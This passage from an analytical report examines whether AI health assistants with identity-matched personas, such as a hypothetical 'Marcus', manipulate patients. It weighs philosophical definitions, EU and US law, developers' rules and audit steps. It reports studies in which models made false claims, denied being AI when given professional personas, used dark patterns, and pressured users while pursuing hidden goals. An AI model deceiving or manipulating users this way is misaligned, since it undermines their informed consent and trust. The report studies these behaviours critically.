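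*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) assigned AI persuaders to defend either true or false answers, a design that would help an experiment on identity matching distinguish helpful persuasion from harmful persuasion. Models defending false answers made false claims in 94% of conversations. When models made false claims they didn't need, these were mostly wrong details in otherwise correct arguments. A patient could easily miss that kind of error, such as a wrong dose in a message that correctly tells him to keep taking his pills. However, the study did not match the persuaders' identities to those of the people they were trying to persuade.

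Marcus might encourage appropriate reliance by making the patient pay closer attention, or he might make the patient more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong. Even the second effect could do more good than harm if the advice were nearly always right. Suppose Marcus gives 100 pieces of advice, 98 of them correct, and his identity makes the patient ten percentage points more likely to follow each one. The patient would then follow about ten more correct pieces of advice and 0.2 more wrong ones. The harm could still outweigh the benefit if the correct advice covers things the patient would mostly have remembered anyway and a wrong piece doubles his dose. These figures are invented, and no published experiment has measured the real ones.

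## Where rapport becomes manipulation

Even if someone ran that experiment and found that Marcus made patients more likely to follow good advice and no more likely to follow bad advice, an opponent could still object that he manipulated them. The working definition of manipulation, influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgment, doesn't settle this because it leaves "misuses" undefined. Philosophers have proposed more exact definitions, but these differ on whether Marcus's face is manipulative, and sometimes even on whether his life story is.

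### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They contrast it with persuasion and coercion, which are both open. A manager who wants her sales staff to work late can argue that they will earn more commission or threaten to fire them. Either way, the staff understand what she is doing and decide how to respond. A manipulator interferes with the decision without the person noticing, so the person acts on someone else's reasons while believing the decision is their own.

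Two of Susser and colleagues' examples involve a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, friends wave martinis in front of the drinker. This is unkind, but the drinker can see the temptation and struggle against it, so it isn't manipulation. In the other, friends know the drinker worries about gaining weight, and they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them. The drinker stays sober and would agree this was the better choice. Susser and colleagues still call it manipulation because the friends secretly steered the decision.

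Nobody knows everything that shapes their choices, so an influence can go unnoticed without being hidden. Susser and colleagues argue that people rely on assumptions that are usually correct. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can guess roughly why it is there. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to add the warning, that guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. A patient who sees a photograph beside a text message may similarly assume it shows the sender.

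The standard counterexample is a guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter how frightened her parents will be if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, a marketing expert who does not plan to have children. She sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty, and she begins to doubt her decision even though she knows why she is seeing them.

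Susser and colleagues reply that people who know about an influence either can't resist it, which makes it coercion, or give in to a bad reason. Neither description fits Zaire well, because Zaire faces no threat and hasn't accepted any argument. Klenk also objects that, on their definition, an attempt stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Whether the clinic's attempt counts as manipulation would then depend on how alert the patient is, when it should depend on what the clinic did.

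### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the variety of things that people call manipulation, including lying, tempting and sulking. He argues that they all push a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from an ideal:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should pay attention to the ones that are relevant.
- Desires should fit what the person thinks they have reason to do.
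- Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

On this account, manipulating someone means trying to make them fall further short of these ideals as the influencer understands them, just as lying means asserting what the speaker doesn't believe. In *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Werner (2024) considers this the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept.

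The account explains why the same technique can be manipulative in one setting and harmless in another. Describing starving children in vivid detail is not manipulation if the speaker thinks their suffering deserves that much attention. The clinic could defend Marcus's face in the same way if it sincerely thought that the patient distrusts its advice more than the advice deserves, and that a familiar face corrects for this. It could not defend his life story this way, because it knows the story is false.

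Noggle reports an objection from the philosopher Gillian Brock about an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion but sincerely believes in the message. Noggle accepts that this advertiser does not manipulate, though the advertising may be wrong for other reasons. His position is awkward when applied to companies, because under this view a firm that had convinced itself of its product's virtues could use almost any technique without manipulating anyone.

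Nagging and peer pressure are another difficulty because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, they need not give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle has since widened his account to cover them. In the 2025 version, manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake, such as giving in against their better judgment.

### Not caring whether the reasons are good

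Under Klenk's own definition, influence is manipulative when the influencer aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person has to do so. Such influence is careless, but it need not be hidden or false. The definition covers the baby advertisements, because the advertisers would have run them whether or not they showed Zaire a reason to want a child.

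Klenk applies the idea to push messages from the meditation app Headspace. The messages are not manipulative if the designers chose them to show users why mindfulness is worthwhile, but they are if the designers would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app.

The main objection to Klenk's account is that it covers too much. Klenk concedes that a great many sales would count as manipulation, as would the ways parents steer small children. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. This reply is consistent, but it makes "manipulation" a much weaker accusation. A clinic that learned it was manipulating patients in Klenk's sense would still have to work out whether it should stop.

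### When nobody intends to deceive

All three definitions depend on somebody's aims, but an AI system may match a patient's identity without anyone having decided that it should. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) warns that unintended manipulation may be a greater threat than people deliberately using AI to manipulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, it could arise when an algorithm tries different messages and layouts, keeps the ones that increase some target behaviour, and ends up with techniques that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them.

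*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines both terms by their effects. An AI's statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions.

Tarsney's definition avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. It also covers true statements that mislead, such as a politician's remark that "some people" may pay more tax under a plan that raises everyone's. Tarsney bases it on what people themselves would endorse, rather than what is good for them, because he doesn't want developers to decide what is good for people. If the definition were based on people's good, a system could exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise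 and still count as honest because people exercised more.

Honest mistakes are a problem for this definition. Suppose a clerk enters the wrong opening hours for the barbershop and the assistant repeats them. The patient now believes something he would reject with full information, so by this definition the assistant has deceived him, though most people would call it an error. Tarsney could answer that patients need protection from both deception and error, and that his definition sets a standard for machines rather than assigning blame. But people still need a way to distinguish a clinic that lies from one that enters the wrong hours by mistake.

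### Five versions of the assistant

Comparing the definitions requires splitting the clinic's membership claim into two versions. In one, Marcus says, "As a Black man, I know why you don't trust that clinic." In the other, he says, "I remember skipping my pills until it scared me." The second line is modelled on an example persona line from Oh and colleagues: "I remember feeling overwhelmed at my own job."

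The table applies to a patient for whom the pill is right. The clinic told him at the start that the assistant is software, but not that it had chosen the persona to match him.

| Version | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Leading astray (Noggle) | Careless influence (Klenk) | Away from informed beliefs or choices (Tarsney) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's dialect | Only if he can't tell why the assistant uses it | Only if the clinic seeks more trust than it thinks it deserves | Not if the clinic chose it to make its reasons clearer | Deceptive if he infers that a person is writing |
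| Local knowledge | No | No | No | No, if accurate |
| Matched face | Probably, since he doesn't know why he was given it | Only if the clinic seeks more trust than it thinks it deserves | Yes, if the clinic chose it just because it works | Deceptive if he infers that the software shares his experience |
| "As a Black man, I know" | Yes | Yes | Probably, since the claim adds no reason to take the pill | Deceptive if he believes it |
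| Invented memory | Yes | Yes | Not if the clinic chose it to convey a real risk | Deceptive if he believes it |

Local knowledge is acceptable under every definition if it is accurate and the clinic offers it because it is useful. The definitions disagree in a more surprising way about the invented memory. High blood pressure can do damage without causing symptoms, and a story about a frightening reading might help a patient understand that. If the clinic would not have used the story unless it conveyed this risk, Klenk's definition does not count it as manipulation, even though it is a lie.

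Tarsney's definitions also separate deception from manipulation. If the patient would choose to take the pill after hearing everything relevant, a false story that gets him to take it deceives him without manipulating him. Susser and colleagues would disagree, since they consider their drinker manipulated even though he also ended up with the choice he preferred.

The face is difficult to judge because two clinics could use the same photograph and only one of them would be manipulating its patients. Whether a clinic is manipulating a patient depends on what he knows about why he is seeing the face, how much trust the clinic thinks it deserves, how the clinic chose the picture, and what he infers from it.

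Some philosophers doubt that a sharp line separates rapport from manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation is a matter of degree. An influence is more manipulative the more it has features such as being hard to see through or exploiting a psychological weakness. On his view, the clinic should ask how manipulative each version is and whether its added benefit justifies that degree of manipulation.

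### Whether an AI label cures a false memory

The invented memory can mislead even a patient who knows Marcus is software. He knows that software has no blood pressure, so he won't believe the story happened to Marcus, but he can still believe that someone like himself skipped his pills and regretted it.

A story is evidence for a claim only if the speaker would be more likely to tell it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 50% chance that skipping his pills is dangerous. He also thinks the barber would be twice as likely to have had a scare if skipping them is dangerous as if it isn't. Hearing about the barber's scare should raise his estimate to about 67%, because the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1.

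Marcus's story should leave the estimate at 50%, since the clinic could have written it either way. At most, the story shows that the clinic wants him to take the pill, which he already knew from its advice. If he treats Marcus's story like the barber's, he becomes 17 percentage points more confident for no good reason. These figures are invented. He could make this error without thinking that Marcus is human, because he might assume that the software is passing on a real patient's experience, as one woman in the breast-screening trial suggested it should.

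*Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025) distinguishes deception through misleading content from the mistake of taking a chatbot for a friend or therapist. An AI label addresses the mistake about what Marcus is, but not the misleading content of his story. To correct that, the clinic would have to either label the story itself, for example with "Here is a made-up example," or replace it with a true story from a patient who had agreed to share it. Either would keep the useful warning, and the true story would also give the patient some real evidence.

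### When the user chose the persona

According to the fiction defence, a persona's false statements are harmless when both sides know they are part of a performance. This view has some merit, since the Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that playing on people's emotions in a drama, or misdirecting an opponent in a game, may not be wrong at all.

But the objection to false testimony still applies when the clinic uses Marcus's story to support its advice, much as it would apply to an actor who invented an illness to advertise heart pills.

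Choosing a persona helps users understand that it is fictional, but doesn't guarantee that they do. Oh and colleagues let participants pick their persona but didn't ask whether they thought its history was true. Some may have been playing along, while others may have believed its career advice came from real experience.

*Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) offers one explanation of how this could happen. It draws on media scholar Simone Natale's idea of "banal deception", in which people are involved in their own deception through ordinary use of a technology. A patient might go along with Marcus because it makes the conversation easier, and gradually lose track of which parts are invented. The paper suggests adding friction, such as tools that help users notice what is happening.

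A user who asks a companion to play a part usually understands that the part is fictional. For a health assistant, two conditions would preserve that understanding. The assistant must step out of character when the patient sincerely asks whether something is true, and its medical reasons must still make sense without the story. If the patient requested Marcus's biography and the clinic met both conditions, the false-testimony objection would be much weaker. It would still apply if the only reason the assistant gave were "it scared me", which depends on the story.

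### Whether good results excuse a false claim

Suppose the invented memory did get more men to take their pills. Many philosophers think manipulation always counts against an action but that a good enough result can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. In another example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and someone manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The manipulation may be justified in both cases, but it would have been better to find an honest way.

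The clinic nearly always has an honest alternative to lying. It can explain the risk, ask about side effects, or find a patient willing to tell his own story. To justify the lie, the clinic would have to show that lying works better than these options, not merely better than a curt reminder, and no experiment has compared them.

Tarsney has a more general objection to AI systems that deceive people for their own good. Deciding when a lie is beneficial requires judgments about evidence and values, and a system that makes them will favour the beliefs and values of its developers or regulators. Where the judgments aren't controversial, he thinks paternalism is generally unnecessary. That seems too strong, because people often fail to do things they agree they should do, such as taking their pills. But a patient who agrees that he should take them can ask for reminders, which help him without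 deceiving him.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes deception as carrying "process harm" because it always bypasses a person's rational decision-making. This is particularly important in medicine, where patients are supposed to give informed consent. A man who accepts a drug and its side effects because of a false story has agreed on false grounds, even if the drug works.

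Patients who discover a lie may also stop using the assistant. As a hypothetical example, suppose the story persuades five more patients in every hundred, but 20 in every hundred later learn that it was invented, and a third of those stop using the assistant. The clinic would lose more patients than it had persuaded. The risk is greatest in the communities that supporters most want to help, because some of their distrust comes from health officials who deceived them before.

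### How a machine differs from a tactful doctor

Supporters can point out that doctors often adjust how they speak. A doctor may drop jargon with one patient, talk about football with another, and slip into the dialect she grew up with when a patient uses it. None of this gives the patient a medical reason to do anything, yet few people would call it manipulative. The encyclopedia entry makes a similar point about dressing up for a job interview.

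The comparison supports adapting the assistant's language, but not letting it make false claims. A White doctor who told a patient "as a Black man, I know" would be lying, and good bedside manner would not excuse it. The same standard would be enough to rule out Marcus's claimed identity and invented memory.

Scale is one reason to hold a machine to a stricter standard. Tarsney notes that people tolerate mild deceptions from each other, such as a teacher feigning confidence that a student will master the material. People have learned to expect and allow for these deceptions, and their abilities are similar enough to limit how far one person can exploit another. AI systems can produce persuasive material in far greater quantities than people can, and they may become much better at persuasion.

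Inferring what a patient is like seems less important in itself, since doctors do it too. But a patient can usually see a doctor doing it and correct her, whereas a system might draw on his records or old messages without his knowledge. For Susser and colleagues, targeting isn't necessary for manipulation but makes it more worrying, because the influencer can aim at a particular person's weaknesses. Asking the patient how he would like the system to write would avoid most of this problem.

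Whose interest the influence serves doesn't separate people from machines either. A bad motive makes the influence worse in both cases. Some doctors earn more by recommending more treatment, and an assistant could be designed entirely for the patient's benefit.

Most importantly, the clinic can keep whichever version of Marcus works best without knowing why it works, whereas a doctor can usually explain why she used a particular phrase. Klenk's definition fits this case well, since the clinic would be selecting for results whether or not that version gave patients better reasons.

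The clinic can't avoid giving its assistant a voice, but it still has to justify choosing the one that patients are least likely to question. Supporters might return to the neutrality argument and say that, since no voice is neutral, the clinic may as well pick a helpful one. The encyclopedia entry answers this kind of argument with the example of a crowded subway car, where a passenger can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

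### Three tests and where they fail

The definitions suggest three practical tests. Each gives the wrong answer in some cases.

**Would the effect survive full disclosure?** To apply this test, the clinic would have to go beyond an AI label and say something like "Marcus is software, his story is invented, and we gave him this face because you may trust it more." If the patient still found the advice convincing, its influence wouldn't have depended on hiding anything. But the baby advertisements would also pass, because they affect Zaire even though she knows how they work. Harmless conduct can also fail the test. A nurse who chats about a patient's holiday to distract him from an injection might spoil the effect by explaining it, but she hasn't manipulated him.

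**Would the user endorse the influence afterwards?** This test gives a better answer about the advertisements, since Zaire would probably resent them. But its answer can depend on luck. A patient whose blood pressure fell might forgive Marcus's invented memory, while another who reacted badly to the same pill might be furious about the same lie. A persona could also win people's approval by making them attached to it.

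Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions would help with the problem of luck, because he intends them to be ones researchers could actually put people in. The clinic could show patients the full script and the reasons for it, give them time to think, and ask for their verdict before anyone knew how the treatment had gone.

**Does the influence track the quality of the advice?** Suppose patients follow 60% of the plain assistant's good advice and 20% of its bad advice. If they follow 70% and 20% with Marcus, he has helped them choose better, but if they follow 70% and 30%, he has only made them more compliant. A dishonest persona could still pass this test by telling its false story only when its advice was right. A kind human nurse might fail it, because patients who like her may follow her mistakes as readily as her good advice.

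Each test misses different cases, so using all three would catch more manipulation than using any one alone. A grateful patient might endorse the invented memory, for instance, but the memory could still fail the disclosure test if it stopped persuading people once they knew the clinic had made it up. Requiring a persona to pass all three tests would sometimes rule out harmless warmth. That is probably acceptable for a health assistant, because the clinic can try another version much more easily than it can regain a patient's trust.

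## What law and developers' rules permit

A clinic could fail all three tests without breaking the law. Neither EU nor US federal law has a rule specifically for identity-matched personas, so their legality depends on broader rules about manipulation, disclosure, personal data, consumer protection and discrimination.

Three cases show where those rules differ. In each, the assistant tells the patient at the start that it is an AI. In the first, the clinic gives the assistant Marcus's name and face because the patient's records list him as Black. In the second, Marcus also claims to have skipped his own pills. In the third, the clinic doesn't assign a persona, but the assistant guesses the patient's race from his messages and adopts a matching persona without telling him. The clinic is American, so EU law would matter only if the clinic offered the assistant to people in the EU.

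### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as well as subliminal ones, but only under strict conditions. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, all of the following must be true:

1. A company or other body sells, supplies or uses the AI system.
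2. The system uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique aims to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or has that effect, and so leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made.
4. That choice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Marcus's invented past is false information meant to influence the patient, so it could count as a deceptive technique. But if it gets the patient to take a pill that is right for him, it causes no significant harm and the ban doesn't apply. None of the philosophers' definitions of manipulation requires significant harm.

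The clinic would be at much greater risk if Marcus gave dangerous advice. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses to push them into exercising without rest or water. If that is likely to cause a heart attack and the provider has taken no proper precautions, the ban applies even if the provider did not intend the harm. The ban also covers manipulative techniques that a system learns in training without anyone planning them, which matters for a clinic that keeps whichever version of Marcus patients obey most. Labelling Marcus as an AI helps, but the Commission notes that a labelled chatbot can still break the ban.

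Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Act's explanatory notes, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, mention ethnic and religious minorities as examples. An opponent could argue that Marcus exploits a minority's distrust of clinics. This ban requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, but not proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

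A company that violates either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission thinks regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are severe. But its guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the bans.

### Telling people they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI. Amendments that took effect a few days earlier postponed many of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains, but they did not postpone the disclosure duty.

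The amendments gave generative systems already on the market extra time, until 2 December 2026, to put machine-readable marks in their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). These marks help software detect AI-generated content, but a patient reading Marcus's messages wouldn't see them.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but a system that gives health advice will probably need to repeat it. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". The system must also identify itself as an AI when a user asks what it is.

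Providers can skip the notice if it is obvious that the other party is an AI. The clinic could hardly rely on this exception, because the Commission considers that a human profile picture makes this less obvious.

The picture may need a label of its own. Article 50 requires organisations to disclose deep fakes, and the European Commission interprets that term to include "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas", even if the person shown never existed. A photorealistic AI-generated picture of Marcus would probably qualify, but a cartoon probably wouldn't, and a stock photograph of a real man would not be AI-generated.

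The narrower rule for text covers only AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, which excludes a private message to a patient. The clinic might therefore have to label Marcus's face as artificial without having to label his life story as invented. Article 50 also does not require the clinic to tell the patient that it chose Marcus's race to match his own.

Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the business federation FEDIL. A persona that complies with Article 50 can still be unlawful. The European Commission notes that EU consumer law separately prohibits businesses from misleading people about the main characteristics of a service. A company that sold access to Marcus as advice from someone who had "been there" could break that law even if it labelled Marcus as an AI.

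### Guessing race, religion or sexuality

The AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer an individual's race, religious beliefs or sexual orientation. A telephone version of the assistant that analysed callers' voices to guess their race would probably be illegal, whatever it did with the guess. But this ban doesn't cover a guess based on the content of a text message, such as a mention of Kwanzaa.

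The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can cover that guess. It prohibits processing personal data that reveals someone's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to information that reveals sexual orientation only indirectly. It ruled in 2023 that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so a clinic couldn't defend itself by showing that its model is often wrong.

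The clinic could try to rely on another exception, for data processing that is necessary to provide health care. It would have to argue that the patient's care required a racially matched persona, and there is little experimental evidence for that. The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people why they are processing their data, which is the closest EU law comes to requiring them to disclose the match itself.

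These rules may change. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026.

The law is less clear when nobody designed the system to guess the patient's race. A model may drift towards a matching persona because of cultural cues, much as the models tested by Yan and colleagues changed their film recommendations. The clinic may then have no record that the patient is Black and may not know that the persona was matched. A regulator could argue that the model still processed data revealing the patient's race, but would struggle to prove what the model had inferred.

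### Deception under US law

In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the test the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to affect their decisions. When a business targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message.

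This test is easier to meet than Article 5's because the FTC doesn't have to prove that the business intended to deceive or that the deception is likely to cause significant harm. The agency also presumes that claims about health matter to consumers. Marcus's invented memory could therefore be deceptive even if the pill is good for the patient.

The AI label gives the clinic a possible defence, but a patient might still think the story came from a real person. The FTC would need evidence of what people believe after reading the label and the story together.

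An FTC rule in force since October 2024 also bans fake consumer testimonials, including those from people who don't exist or never used the product. If the clinic sells a treatment and Marcus claims it worked for him, his story closely resembles a fake testimonial. It is less clear whether the rule covers a memory that only encourages a patient to take pills he already has, or whether a private chat counts as advertising.

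The FTC Act generally doesn't cover genuine nonprofit organisations, which run many American hospitals and clinics. This leaves a large gap in the FTC's authority over health care, though state consumer-protection laws may apply to these nonprofits instead.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and the company behind Character.AI, to answer questions about their companion chatbots, including how they develop and approve characters. That inquiry focused on children and teenagers. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reports a newer investigation into possible consumer-protection violations at those two companies. It could affect how developers describe and restrict their models, but it reportedly concerns safety incidents rather than matched personas.

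### State chatbot laws

Several states have more specific rules. The table covers four Californian laws and one from New York.

| Law | In force since | What it does | What it would mean for Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 | July 2019 | Bans using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | A clear AI label is enough |
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Requires clinics to disclose that AI wrote a message about a patient's clinical information, and to explain how to reach a human | The clinic needs a notice unless a licensed professional reviews the message first |
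| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Requires companion chatbots to remind users that they aren't human, including every three hours in a long session | Applies only if Marcus counts as a companion |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human | Applies only if Marcus counts as a companion |
| California AB 489 | January 2026 | Bans terms, letters or phrases implying that a licensed human professional is giving the advice | The clinic can't present him as "Dr. Marcus" in a way that implies a real doctor |

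AB 489 is the closest of these to a ban on false membership claims, because it applies to false impressions of who is speaking that give advice undeserved authority. But it covers only the authority that comes from a professional licence. It bars Marcus from implying that he is a doctor, but not from implying that he is a Black man with high blood pressure.

The wording may also permit visual cues such as ALEX's lab coat and stethoscope, which can suggest a medical licence without using any "term, letter, or phrase". A regulator could still object if accompanying words made the coat more misleading.

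### Whether assigning a persona by race is discrimination

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibit racial discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A clinic that gives the Black persona Marcus to its Black patients and a White persona to its White patients is sorting them by race. A patient who sued would still have to show that the clinic treated him worse by doing so.

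That would be easiest if the two personas gave different advice. *Beyond Accuracy* found that adding a demographic description to a clinical question can change a model's answer. A clinic that tells the model to play a Black man for Black patients therefore can't assume that only the picture differs. If Black patients got less accurate advice as a result, the clinic would find the practice very hard to defend.

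A clinic that assigned chatbot personas by race could argue that patients lost nothing if only the name and face differed. A patient could reply that being sorted by race is itself an injury, and US courts have been hostile to separate treatment by race even when institutions present it as equal. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions strengthens the patient's argument, because it rejected racial classifications meant to help minority applicants. But a chatbot's face is very different from a university place, and no settled case law covers personas assigned by race.

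Letting every patient choose from the same menu of personas avoids most of the problem. With human staff, even a patient's choice can lead to discrimination. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that an Indiana nursing home had violated employment law by honoring a resident's refusal of Black carers, which kept a Black nursing assistant from doing part of her job. A patient who picks or rejects Marcus doesn't restrict anyone's work in that way.

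### What developers' rules add

Most clinics would build an assistant on another company's model, so they would also have to work within that company's rules on how the model should behave or what customers may do with it.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI's models should behave. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Developers have considerable freedom within it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes most of the Spec as guidelines that developers and users can override, though OpenAI also wants models to avoid "steering users with an agenda".

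The OpenAI *Model Spec* (2025) added a commitment that personalisation in OpenAI's own products would never override any principle ranked above a guideline. The company encouraged outside developers, such as the clinic, to do the same, "though we do not require it", subject to its separate usage policies. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update to the *Model Spec* added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A model that follows such a rule should be reluctant to suggest that it has taken blood pressure pills.

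Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, an operator can give Claude a persona but cannot have it deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks. Claude also must not manipulate users against their interests or help an operator illegally discriminate against them.

Claude's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions and make an exception for role-play that the user has set up. Claude could therefore play Marcus and tell his life story to the patient who asks for them, at least as fiction. If the clinic wrote the story and Claude presented it as a reason to take a pill, the exception wouldn't apply, and Claude should probably refuse to tell it. The rules are less clear about Marcus's face, which the clinic can display beside the chat without involving Claude.

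The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI bars people from using the AI to deceive others with misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health. This resembles California's rule about medical licences. Whether Google's policy covers Marcus depends on whether having lived with an illness counts as expertise.

Microsoft's September draft code of conduct for AI is mainly about keeping models under human control, which it ranks above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to revise it to guide development from 2027, so the draft does not limit Marcus now.

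Patients generally can't enforce any of these documents, and a clinic that dislikes one developer's rules can switch to a model with looser ones. But a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving consumers, and the FTC has long brought cases against companies that broke their privacy promises. A developer's published rule can therefore have some legal force against the developer even where no statute requires the rule.

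### The three cases compared

The table assumes that the clinic is within the FTC's reach and that the advice is medically sound.

| Case | EU law | US law | Developers' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched face with an AI label | The notice is enough under the AI Act, though a realistic AI-made picture probably needs its own label; using race from the records needs a legal basis under the GDPR | Probably not deceptive; assigning it by race could be discriminatory | Generally allowed as a persona |
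| Labelled AI claiming a shared past | The manipulation ban probably doesn't apply without significant harm; consumer law might | Deceptive if patients are likely to believe the story and act on it | Anthropic's honesty rules probably forbid it unless the user set up the role-play |
| Inferred match that the user isn't told about | The GDPR probably forbids it without explicit consent | No clear federal rule; some state privacy laws may require consent | Mostly limited to general rules on honesty, privacy and discrimination |

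The matched face is the easiest to defend legally, even though it could be manipulative under some philosophical definitions. The clinic has to say that Marcus is an AI but doesn't have to explain why he is Black. A patient has no clear right to know whether the clinic is trying to win his trust, except perhaps under the GDPR.

The AI Act leaves a gap for false claims to a shared past, because a labelled chatbot can tell a helpful lie of this kind and still comply with Articles 5 and 50. US law may cover such lies better, but only if patients believe them. The outcome is hard to predict because researchers haven't measured how many people believe such a story when they know a machine is telling it.

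In the United States, the widest legal gap concerns undisclosed guesses about a person's identity. States such as Colorado and Virginia require consent before a business processes data revealing someone's race or religion, but they exempt much of the health information that federal privacy rules cover. Those rules restrict how a clinic uses and shares medical records, but weren't written to stop it from adjusting a chatbot's personality.

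Lawmakers could close much of this gap by requiring operators to tell users when a persona has been chosen to match them and which parts of its story are invented. But if the model drifts towards matching a user without being instructed to, the operator won't be able to disclose this unless it has tested for the drift.

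## How to audit an identity-matched persona

Testing for drift can be part of a wider audit that also checks whether a persona makes false claims, caricatures people or leads them to accept bad advice. There is no established audit for identity-matched personas, but researchers have developed methods for most of its parts. For the clinic's assistant, Marcus, an auditor could combine them in six steps:

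1. Obtain the persona's instructions, the data that the clinic uses to match it to patients, and the clinic's goal.
2. Send in pairs of test users who differ only in cues to their identity, and compare the replies.
3. Count the persona's claims to belong to a group or to have lived through something, and ask it directly whether it is an AI.
4. Have members of the group rate the conversations for caricature.
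5. Run a trial with volunteers to see how matching affects their response to sound and unsound advice.
6. Monitor the persona after launch.

The first three steps need only documents and software, so they can expose a bad persona before the clinic pays for a trial.

### Obtaining the instructions and the goal

An auditor who can only chat with Marcus has to guess why he behaves as he does. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) faced this limit in *DarkBench*. They wrote 660 prompts to test 14 language models for "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate users, such as feigning friendship to keep them talking. On average, the models showed these patterns in 48% of conversations. They couldn't systematically test commercial chatbots with their private instructions, so the results describe the underlying models. Those models are now old, and the prompts were written to provoke bad behaviour,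 so the 48% doesn't estimate how often these patterns occur in ordinary use.

Instructions can greatly affect a model's honesty. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked 16 models how they had acquired their knowledge, along with three similar questions. With neutral instructions, more than 99% of replies acknowledged that the speaker was an AI. When the instructions told the models that they were professionals, such as a neurosurgeon or a classical musician, only 36.2% of replies did, and some models described medical school and surgical training. A developer's assurance that its model is honest by default is therefore weak evidence that Marcus is honest, so the auditor has to test the model with the clinic's own instructions.

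The persona's goal matters as well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that was told to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, the first version used at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, in 30.3% of its replies. The second still did so in 8.8%. An innocent-looking instruction to "get patients to take their pills" might likewise lead Marcus to pressure them.

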